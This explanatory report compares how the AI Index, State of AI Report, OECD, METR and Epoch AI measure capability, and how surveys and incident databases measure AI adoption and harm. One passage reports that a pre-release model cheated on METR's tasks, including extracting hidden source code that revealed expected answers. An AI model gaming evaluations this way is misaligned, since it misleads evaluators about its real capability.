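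The scaling also makes one of Stanford's headline findings easy to misread. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year. The technical performance chapter repeats those figures in its text without mentioning the baseline, which could suggest that models now fix almost every bug, although the leading model on the chapter's chart fixed 76.8%.

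Stanford states that it assumes company-reported results are accurate, but the same chapter gives several reasons to doubt this. Independent testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported. Developers use unusual prompting techniques that make their results hard to compare, and the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb a leaderboard and of possibly training on test data, which Meta disputed. Because the main chart uses only the best score each year, a single inflated result can raise a line on it.

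Some tests also contain bad questions. Stanford reports that 2% of questions were invalid on one widely used mathematics test and 42% on another, GSM8K. The 42% figure is probably a misreading of the source chart, whose axis is labelled "Precision@50". That term usually means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. If so, 42% applies only to the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most suspicious, and the share of bad questions in the whole test is much lower.

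Stanford's most important warning is about saturation, which occurs when models score so high that a test no longer separates them. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the top 15 models scored between 87% and 91.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists designed to stay hard for years, the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in one year.

Later models have confirmed this warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in autumn 2026, gives scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which the best score Stanford reported was 84.6%.

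OSWorld also has a successor, OSWorld 2.0, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6%, almost exactly what students scored on the original. The matching scores don't show that AI has just drawn level with people at using computers, because the new tasks are much longer. Astra takes about 40 minutes for each, while the students took a median of about two minutes for the old ones. Stanford's finding that agents fail about one task in three describes their performance in early 2026 on the original test, which developers are already replacing.

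### Choosing among other people's tests

Benaich has no fixed formula for drawing conclusions from the results he selects. In the 2026 State of AI Report, he describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and presents two rankings. Anthropic leads on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, while Google leads on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers.

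Artificial Analysis and Arena can rank models differently and both be right, because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis gives models the same set of tests and combines the results. On Arena, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A curt but correct model can therefore lose on Arena to a pleasant one that is slightly wrong. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that voters may favour longer answers, certain styles, or whichever answer they see first.

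Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model topped a third ranking, the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An editor could therefore have named any of the three companies as the single leader and cited a respectable source. Benaich avoided choosing one by showing two rankings that disagree.

He also cites an experiment that shows how much a score depends on things other than the model. Researchers changed the tools, background information and feedback available to GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, but left the model alone. Its success rate on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. This 13-point gain is about twice the gap between first and tenth place on Stanford's chart for the same benchmark. Stanford included only results that used the same surrounding software, which is the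 right precaution, but the results in many company announcements can't be compared this way.

Benaich's evidence includes his own experience. He found Anthropic's Opus 4.6 good, Opus 5 worse and Opus 5.5 good again. Nobody can check these impressions, and another user may have had the opposite ones. But when several models score above 90% on the same test, a heavy user may notice differences that the test can't detect. The weakness of his overall approach is that readers see only the results he chose and can't tell which he left out.

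### Nine abilities and five levels

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators measure how far AI has come on each of nine human abilities. The OECD published them in June 2025 as a beta version because it still wanted criticism and expected to revise them. Three of the abilities concern the physical world: vision, object handling and robotic intelligence. The other six are language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, knowledge (together with learning and memory), and critical thinking (together with metacognition, or awareness of one's own thinking).

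The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains how experts built the scales. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and specialists in testing described five levels for each ability, in order of difficulty for AI. Level 1 covers problems that engineers have solved, such as finding documents with a search engine. Level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. Each level is supposed to differ in kind from the one below it, so doing the same thing faster or more accurately does not raise a system's level.

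The experts then looked for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. They used formal tests where these existed, and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of particular systems and their own judgement. The rating describes the state of the art in general, so any single system may lack some of the abilities it implies. Another 25 researchers reviewed the framework and the individual scales in late 2024.

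The OECD set the ratings in November 2024. Four of the nine ratings were at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. The other five were at level 2.

The OECD contrasts its approach with that of the AI Index, which it says treats benchmark scores "without any comparison to human abilities". That is unfair to Stanford, which compares many of its scores with a human baseline. The OECD's argument that benchmarks cover only some of what people do is stronger. A score on graduate physics questions does not help a minister judge whether AI could look after children or lead a meeting. The OECD's social interaction scale at least addresses that question.

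But social interaction and creativity also have the fewest formal tests, so the ratings most useful to that minister depend most on the experts' opinions. The OECD admits this, and also that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so level 3 in one ability may be a much greater achievement than level 3 in another.

The order of the levels is also a problem, because a system at level 3 should be able to do everything at levels 1 and 2, yet AI often succeeds at hard tasks while failing easy ones. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading clock faces was right only 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Such uneven abilities are hard to place on a scale of five ordered levels. If experts apply the reliability rule strictly, one persistent weakness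 can keep a rating low through years of rapid progress.

The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts, and intended to start developing new tests in 2027. It does not seem to have published new ratings since those of November 2024. Those ratings predate almost all the progress in AI agents that Stanford describes, including the rise in OSWorld scores from about 12% to 66.3%, so they are not a reliable description of AI in late 2026.

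### The length of a task

METR reports an AI system's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An AI agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes an expert two hours in 15 minutes, and the figure does not imply that the agent can work unsupervised for two hours.

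METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and computer programs can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. It then has the AI agent attempt each task several times and records each attempt as a success or a failure.

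The last step is to fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a convenient example, because tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, quotes two points on METR's curve for it. GPT-5 had a 50% chance on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and an 80% chance on tasks of 25 minutes. The second point gives β:

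- log₂(137 ÷ 25) ≈ 2.45
- an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39
- β ≈ 1.39 ÷ 2.45 ≈ 0.57

For a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes, log₂(137 ÷ 480) is about −1.81. Multiplying by 0.57 gives −1.03, and the formula then gives GPT-5 about a 26% chance of success. For a one-hour task the chance is about 66%, so GPT-5 would still fail about a third of the time.

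The 50% is an average over different tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR compares AI agents with people who see each task for the first time, like a freelancer or a new employee, and who would work faster in a job they knew. The tasks also have clear instructions and measures of success, which most office work lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can take over a working day.

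In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, and rises steadily elsewhere. Improving from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent speed of earlier progress may come from models crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises.

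The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, also on LessWrong, points out that METR ignores failed human attempts. Accounting for them raises the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR's human testers were systematically better on the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

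By early 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. In May, METR added a warning that its task set could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

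METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated too often for METR to score it, because its time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI had shared confidential information and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary.

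*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's update of 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's main result, that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The increase from GPT-5's 137 minutes to 40 hours is just over four doublings, which would take about 15 months at that pace. This closely matches the time between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the update, although METR used different tasks for each measurement.

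Progress has sped up. Cotra estimates that the pace from 2019 to 2025 was a little less than two doublings a year. In January 2026, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours.

The update also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models most easily on work that a computer can check, and METR's original tasks consisted of such work. A one-week horizon on those tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model would handle a week of deciding what to research.

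### Putting different benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to deal with saturation. No single test can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, because a test suited to the first is too easy for the second. The index compares them through models released in between that were scored on both old and new tests.

The method comes from the statistics of school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers. Epoch AI assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which measures how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones:

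expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A computer program searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

As an invented example, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one. A model with a capability of 160 should score 73% on the new test. Even if it never took the old test, the formula predicts a score of 95% there.

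The predictions depend only on differences between capabilities, so Epoch AI had to choose a zero point and a unit. When it launched the index in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 therefore puts it further above GPT-5 than a typical rival is, but doesn't mean Astra is 11% more capable than GPT-5.

The weak point of an overall index is the assumption that capability is one thing. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. A company choosing between the two for coding by the overall index would have picked Astra, the weaker one at software engineering.

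The index is also limited by the benchmarks that go into it. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken its top two places. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also charts time horizons, but it takes them directly from METR, so it adds no independent evidence for METR's trend.

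### How far behind is China?

The second headline finding of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model ahead by just 2.7% in March 2026. Stanford's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Shana Lynch, 2026), puts this under the heading "The Lead Evaporates".

The 2.7% comes from Arena ratings, where Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the lower rating. But a percentage of an Arena rating has no meaning, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, all its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%.

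The difference in points does have a meaning. In the chess system that Arena borrowed, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) ≈ 0.56

So voters who compared the two models should have preferred the American one about 56 times in 100. The advantage is small but real, and it reflects which answers people like.

Stanford also states that American and Chinese models traded the lead several times from early 2025, but the figures in its text don't show this. The smallest gap in the text is from February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the leading American model, a difference too small for voters to notice.

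Other charts in the same edition of the AI Index show very different gaps. All are from early 2026, and newer models have since made them outdated.

| Test | Best American model | Best Chinese model shown | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 76.8% | 75.8% | 1.0 |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | 70.2% | 68.4% | 1.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 91.2% | 87.8% | 3.4 |
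| MMMU (questions with diagrams) | 88.2% | 84.3% | 3.9 |
| ClockBench (reading clocks) | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |
| Vibe Code Bench (building a web application) | 57.6% | 31.5% | 26.1 |

On ARC-AGI-2, all 15 models in Stanford's chart were American, with scores from 84.6% down to 38.5%. Chinese developers may not have entered their best models, but a reader who saw only that chart would not conclude that the gap between American and Chinese models had closed. The gaps are smallest on tests that have been popular for some time, where every developer has had a chance to catch up, and largest on some newer tests where the leaders still have much room to improve.

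Epoch AI measures the gap in time. Using its Capabilities Index, it estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. The 2.7% gap on Arena is close to that estimate when converted to time. The top American rating on Arena rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, and at that rate a gap of 39 points is about five months' progress.

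METR's evidence is more limited. On the same day in November 2025, it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a horizon of a little under an hour, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with one of about 2 hours 40 minutes. The American model's horizon was about three times as long, or roughly one and a half doublings. That is a lead of about six months if horizons double every four months, and more than ten months at the slower pace of earlier years. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the size of the lead, but the estimate is in the same range as Epoch AI's.

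Benaich's view is mixed. All three companies in his race are American, but he says his earlier prediction that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard was correct. The OECD takes no position because its indicators describe the best AI anywhere and do not distinguish between countries or companies.

A lag of five to ten months fits most of this evidence. Whether that counts as "effectively closed" depends on the use. It does for a business that wants a cheap model to answer customers, but half a year may matter a great deal to a government worried about cyberattacks, because METR's horizon roughly triples in that time.

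### How quickly each measure goes out of date

Stanford stops collecting scores for the AI Index early in the year, publishes them in April and does not update them until the next spring. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the time horizon grew almost sixfold between March and December 2026. Claims made in December about what AI still cannot do are therefore likely to be wrong if they rely on the AI Index, which is better suited to showing trends over several years.

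Benaich's report is more current when it comes out in October, because he revises it until just before publication. But claims about who is ahead go out of date faster than claims about trends. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models within about six weeks of the 2026 edition.

The OECD's ratings were seven months old on publication and are now two years old. Its descriptions of the levels should last much longer, since human abilities change slowly. The OECD could re-rate AI without rewriting them, but it did not build a process for updating the ratings in time.

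METR and Epoch AI can add a model within weeks of its release. METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, and it skips some models altogether. The summer 2026 version of its page had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Its figures can also become outdated when its tasks are too easy for the best models, as happened between May and November. This will probably happen again, because writing longer tasks and paying people to spend a week on each is slow and expensive. Epoch AI can extend its scale more cheaply by adding other organisations' new benchmarks, as long as someone keeps making ones that the best models fail.

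## Measuring how widely AI is used and how often it causes harm

The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025. The US Census Bureau found that about 18% of American businesses were using it at the end of that year. The figures differ because the consultancy McKinsey, which produced the 88% figure, and the Census Bureau asked different people different questions. Similar differences in method explain much of the disagreement over how many individuals use AI and how often it causes harm.

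### Business use

In an online survey, McKinsey asked 1,993 people in 105 countries whether their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT. The 88% is a share of respondents, so a company with five employees in the sample counts five times. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP. If a country produces 20% of the world's output but supplies only 10% of the respondents, each answer from that country counts double. This keeps countries with many respondents from dominating the result, but it doesn't correct for the kinds of company the respondents work for.

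Those companies are unusually large. In McKinsey's latest survey, 37% of the 1,630 respondents grouped by employer revenue work for organisations that take in at least $1 billion a year, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Allen (2026), reports that fewer than 1% of US firms have at least 250 employees and about 57% have fewer than five.

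McKinsey's respondents are also unusually likely to use AI. At least 1,490 of the 1,719 people in the latest survey, or 87%, use it in their own jobs. About 43% of American workers use generative AI at work, according to the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026).

The Census Bureau's sample is much closer to the economy as a whole. The bureau surveys a rotating panel of 1.2 million businesses, most of them small. About 20,000 reply every two weeks, roughly one in ten of those it contacts. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". About 10% said yes in late 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*.

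The bureau then changed the wording to "in any business function". A factory that used AI only in its accounts department now counted, and the total rose to about 18%. Manufacturing had the largest relative increase of the five industries Allen examined, from about 5% to 12%.

Use has since grown under the new wording. The share was 19.8% in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By December it had reached 25%, according to Lichtenberg's Fortune article *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

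The Census Bureau normally counts every business equally, so a supermarket chain counts as much as a corner shop. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, also weights businesses by their number of employees, which raises the share using AI in the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%. The higher figure is the share of employees whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

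The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys senior executives and weights its results in the same way. It got 78% in November 2025. Allen attributes a considerable part of the gap between 18% and 78% to company size. But judging by the working paper's 32%, size accounts for only about 14 of the 60 percentage points. Among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% told the Census Bureau in spring 2026 that they used AI, so giving large firms more weight could not produce a figure near 78%.

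Most of the gap must therefore come from who answers and what they count as use. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. The person who fills in the Census Bureau's form may not know what colleagues use, and 10–11% answered that they didn't know. Others may still be thinking of the more substantial use that the old question covered. A firm that uses AI once a month can also truthfully answer no, because the question covers only two weeks. Light use is common, with 35% of the Atlanta Fed's respondents using AI for an hour a week or less.

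| Survey, 2025 | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | Businesses using AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | Businesses using AI in any function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Employees whose employer uses AI in any function | 32% |
| Household survey of workers | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% |
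| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Employees whose employer uses AI | 78% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | 88% |

Other official figures are close to the Census Bureau's. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The OECD's figure for firms in its member countries was also about a fifth. Eurostat leaves out the smallest firms, which make up most of the Census Bureau's sample, so the similar percentages don't mean that European and American businesses are equally likely to use AI.

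Air Street Capital's summary of the 2025 State of AI Report gives another high figure, stating that 44% of US businesses pay for AI tools. The data cover customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, and Benaich (2025) labels the chart in *State of AI Report 2025* as Ramp customer data. Businesses that choose a young financial technology company are probably quicker than most to buy other new software.

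McKinsey's headline figure can no longer show much growth, just as a benchmark cannot show much progress once every model scores above 90%. McKinsey's figure rose by only one point in 2026, to 89%, while the Census Bureau's rose from 18% to 25% in about a year. McKinsey's questions about the extent of use still show change. Among organisations using AI, the share that had at least begun to scale it up, rather than only experimenting or running pilots, rose from 38% to 44%. By that stricter standard, McKinsey's headline figure for 2025 would have been about a third of respondents.

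The older part of McKinsey's series is hard to interpret because its definition of use has changed several times. In 2017 an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale to count as a user. From 2020 it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in at least one function. Under the latest definition, a company could count as a user because its employees consult ChatGPT every day, even if its managers never adopted any AI tools. The latest change may therefore have contributed to the rise in reported use from 78% to 88%.

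Stanford HAI warns that the McKinsey results are self-reported and only indicate a direction, but the figures are sometimes cited without that warning. For example, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, cites the previous AI Index for the claim that about 78% of organisations worldwide had implemented AI. Stanford's chapter gives two figures for generative AI, 70% in its highlights and 79% in its text and chart. The 79% is probably right, since the text describes growth from 71% the year before.

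Allen recommends the Census Bureau's figure for the share of American businesses that use AI, and treats the executives' 78% as an upper limit on the share of workers who have access to AI. McKinsey's 88% is best read as describing large, internationally connected companies.

### Personal use

Stanford HAI reports in a single takeaway that generative AI reached 53% adoption in three years and that the United States ranks 24th at 28.3%. Both figures are for the United States, but readers could easily take 53% as the worldwide rate and conclude that the United States is far behind.

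The 53% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, which also produced the figures above for use at work. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming publish its quarterly results in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*. The share rose from 48.0% in the first quarter of 2025 to 55.9% in the last, averaging 52.6% over the four quarters. By the second quarter of 2026, the share had reached 61.8%. Respondents with a job answer separate questions about using generative AI for work and outside work, and they count as users if they answer yes to either, however rarely they use it.

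The 28.3% is Microsoft's estimate for the second half of 2025. Stanford calls it survey-based, but Microsoft derives it from records of what people do on Windows computers. Misra and colleagues describe the calculation:

1. Among Windows users who agree to share diagnostic data, Microsoft finds the share who visit any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and its own Copilot. It leaves out people with less than 90 minutes of use in a month, since they may do most things on another device.
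2. It scales this share down according to how many people of working age in the country have a computer or tablet.
3. It estimates the number of people using AI on phones from the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtracts those it expects to use both.

Suppose, for example, that 15% of people use AI on a computer and that mobile traffic equals desktop traffic. Microsoft would assume that phone use is also 15%. It treats computer and phone use as independent, so it would estimate that 2.25% of people (0.15 × 0.15) use AI on both and 27.75% (15 + 15 − 2.25) use it on at least one.

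Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the total is slightly too high because people who use AI on a computer are in reality more likely than others to use it on a phone. Other errors could make it too low. People may use AI on their phones more than general web traffic suggests, and the 19 services don't include AI features in search engines, which survey respondents may count.

Counting occasional users explains little of the gap between the two American figures. Of the workers who told Bick and colleagues in November 2025 that they used generative AI at work, about 86% had done so in the past week. If the same were true of use outside work, counting only weekly users would lower the survey's figure for late 2025 from about 55% to 48%, still far above Microsoft's 28.3%. The survey is better evidence of the level of use in the United States because it doesn't depend on guessing phone use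 from Windows use. Microsoft's advantage is that it applies one method to 147 economies, most of which have no comparable survey.

That makes its data more useful for comparing countries, though not for exact rankings. Denmark, in 20th place, is only 0.4 percentage points ahead of the United States in 24th. Norway's figure of 46.4% is far enough from the United States' to take the difference seriously. Where few users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's result with the world average. This lowers high figures, so it cannot explain why so many European countries rank above the United States.

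Stanford made some errors in copying the data. Its text gives averages of 27% for Europe and 22% for North America, but Misra and colleagues report the reverse. The text also gives 54% for the United Arab Emirates, while Stanford's own chart shows 64%.

Stanford's claim that generative AI spread faster than the internet is probably right, but the comparison is uneven. The 53% figure for generative AI covers people aged 18 to 64. Stanford dates the internet from 1995, but the American survey of internet use in the same chart starts in 2001. The figures for the internet's first three years must therefore come from the chart's other source, which covers people of all ages, including small children. Generative AI also had an advantage because people could use it for free on computers and phones they already owned.

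### The State of AI practitioner survey

Benaich's survey of people who work with AI gives the highest figure for AI use. More than 95% of respondents used AI at work or at home, 76% paid for it themselves, and 92% said it made them more productive. The survey was conducted between July and September 2025. Respondents came from start-ups, public companies and universities in the United States, Britain and the EU, and over 90% were highly educated.

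Most people who answer a long questionnaire from an AI newsletter's author already care about AI. Benaich acknowledges this, describing the respondents as an engaged sample and noting that the survey doesn't measure the population's adoption rate. The Outlook Business article *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* nevertheless applied the result to professionals in general.

The survey is better evidence of what enthusiasts buy and what gets in their way than of how productive AI makes them, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers using AI tools from early that year believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had actually made them 19% slower. McKinsey found a similar contrast in 2026, when 80% of respondents reported that AI had improved their own productivity but only 37% reported any contribution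 to their organisation's operating profit. Benaich mentions no second round of the practitioner survey in his launch essay for 2026, so there is no trend yet.

### The AI Incident Database

Evidence of harm relies even more on what people choose to report. Stanford HAI takes its totals, 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the database, which launched in 2020. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news report. Human editors then decide whether AI was sufficiently involved and whether the case belongs to an incident already listed.

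Manual review makes the records more reliable, but it is slow. Stanford also warns that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Editors keep adding incidents from past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes, so a year's total depends on when someone retrieves it. Stanford's figure of 233 incidents for 2024 is the one it published a year earlier, so it is reasonable to compare it with the first count for 2025, because editors had about the same time to find each year's incidents.

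The incidents themselves are very unequal. Stanford's examples for 2025 include:

- the chatbot Grok producing antisemitic messages and praising Hitler after its developer, xAI, relaxed its filters;
- fraudsters using fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a relationship with him;
- scammers copying the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, to steal customers' payment details.

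A romance fraud with many victims can count as one incident, and so can an offensive message that hurt few people. AI's role also varies. It was obvious in Grok's case, but in the case of the fake shops, Stanford cites only experts' view that AI makes such copying easier. The total counts stories about AI and harm, so it doesn't measure the amount of harm.

### The OECD's incidents monitor

The OECD built a much larger collection by replacing the editors with software. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four kinds of harm:

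- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, not an incident. In this respect its definition of an incident is narrower than the AI Incident Database's, which includes near misses. The OECD's definition is broad in other respects, because "indirectly" could cover a great deal and a publisher's complaint that an AI company copied its books could count as an incident involving a breach of intellectual property law.

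OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out how the software has worked since November 2024:

1. A commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related topics, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o then classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
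3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of an incident's three articles describe a hazard, it becomes a hazard. If no article describes either, the event drops out.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from articles in three leading outlets, and records details such as the country, the type of harm and who suffered it.
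5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

The monitor covers events from one to four days earlier. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles about an event as a separate event. An accident that leads to a lawsuit months later could therefore be counted twice, and the stories that journalists return to most often are the most likely to be duplicated.

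Even a low error rate could also add many false entries, because most AI news is not about harm. The OECD reports that the software analyses about 1,000 events a day and finds around ten incidents or hazards. If it wrongly accepted 1% of the other 990, it would add about ten false entries a day, about as many as the real ones. Checking each article should remove many of these, but the OECD's description of the method gives no error rate.

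Elsewhere, the same description gives an average of 30 incidents and hazards a day. The figure of ten seems out of date, because Stanford's chart of the OECD data shows an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, or about 11 a day, not counting hazards.

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, or about 30 a month. The OECD found roughly eleven times as many over a similar period, and it recorded 435 in January 2026, more than the database's total for all of 2025. Software that reads news in many languages will find events that a few mostly English-speaking editors miss, but it will also include some that they would have rejected or merged. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each effect contributes.

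### More harm or more coverage

Both collections show a steep rise, but both depend largely on the press, so their agreement is weak evidence that harm itself has risen as steeply. The number of reported incidents is roughly the product of three things:

reported incidents = amount of AI use × harmful events per use × share of those events that get reported

The database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of Americans using generative AI rose by about 21% between the second halves of those years. If use everywhere grew at that rate, the other two factors would together have to account for a rise of about 28%. This calculation is rough because existing users also used AI more, and many incidents involve other kinds of AI, such as driverless cars. But reports can rise substantially without each use of AI becoming more dangerous.

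The OECD monitor's developers have compared the number of incidents with the number of all AI-related news events they detect. Incidents have increased, but their share of AI news has remained stable. This would happen if the press were simply writing more about AI, but also if wider use produced more news and more harm at the same rate. The stable share is evidence against the idea that AI news is increasingly about harm.

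The OECD's method also changed in November 2024, when language models replaced older machine-learning techniques. The OECD has been reclassifying earlier events with the new method. Until it finishes, the change in method could partly explain any difference between the figures for early 2024 and 2025.

One set of incident figures in the AI Index doesn't depend on journalists. Stanford and McKinsey asked organisations outside China about their own AI incidents, using the OECD's definition. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported at least one. Among those, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Affected organisations may therefore have had more incidents each, but this result is based on a small number of answers, and companies may not notice or admit every incident.

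The press misses many incidents too. Fraud victims may be too embarrassed to come forward, and someone wrongly refused a loan may never learn that AI was involved. The OECD calls the incidents reported in the media "only the tip of the iceberg", and its *AI Incidents* page explains that it started with news reports because many other incidents never become public. The OECD doesn't check the articles' accuracy. The collections can therefore exaggerate how fast harm is growing while greatly understating how much there is.

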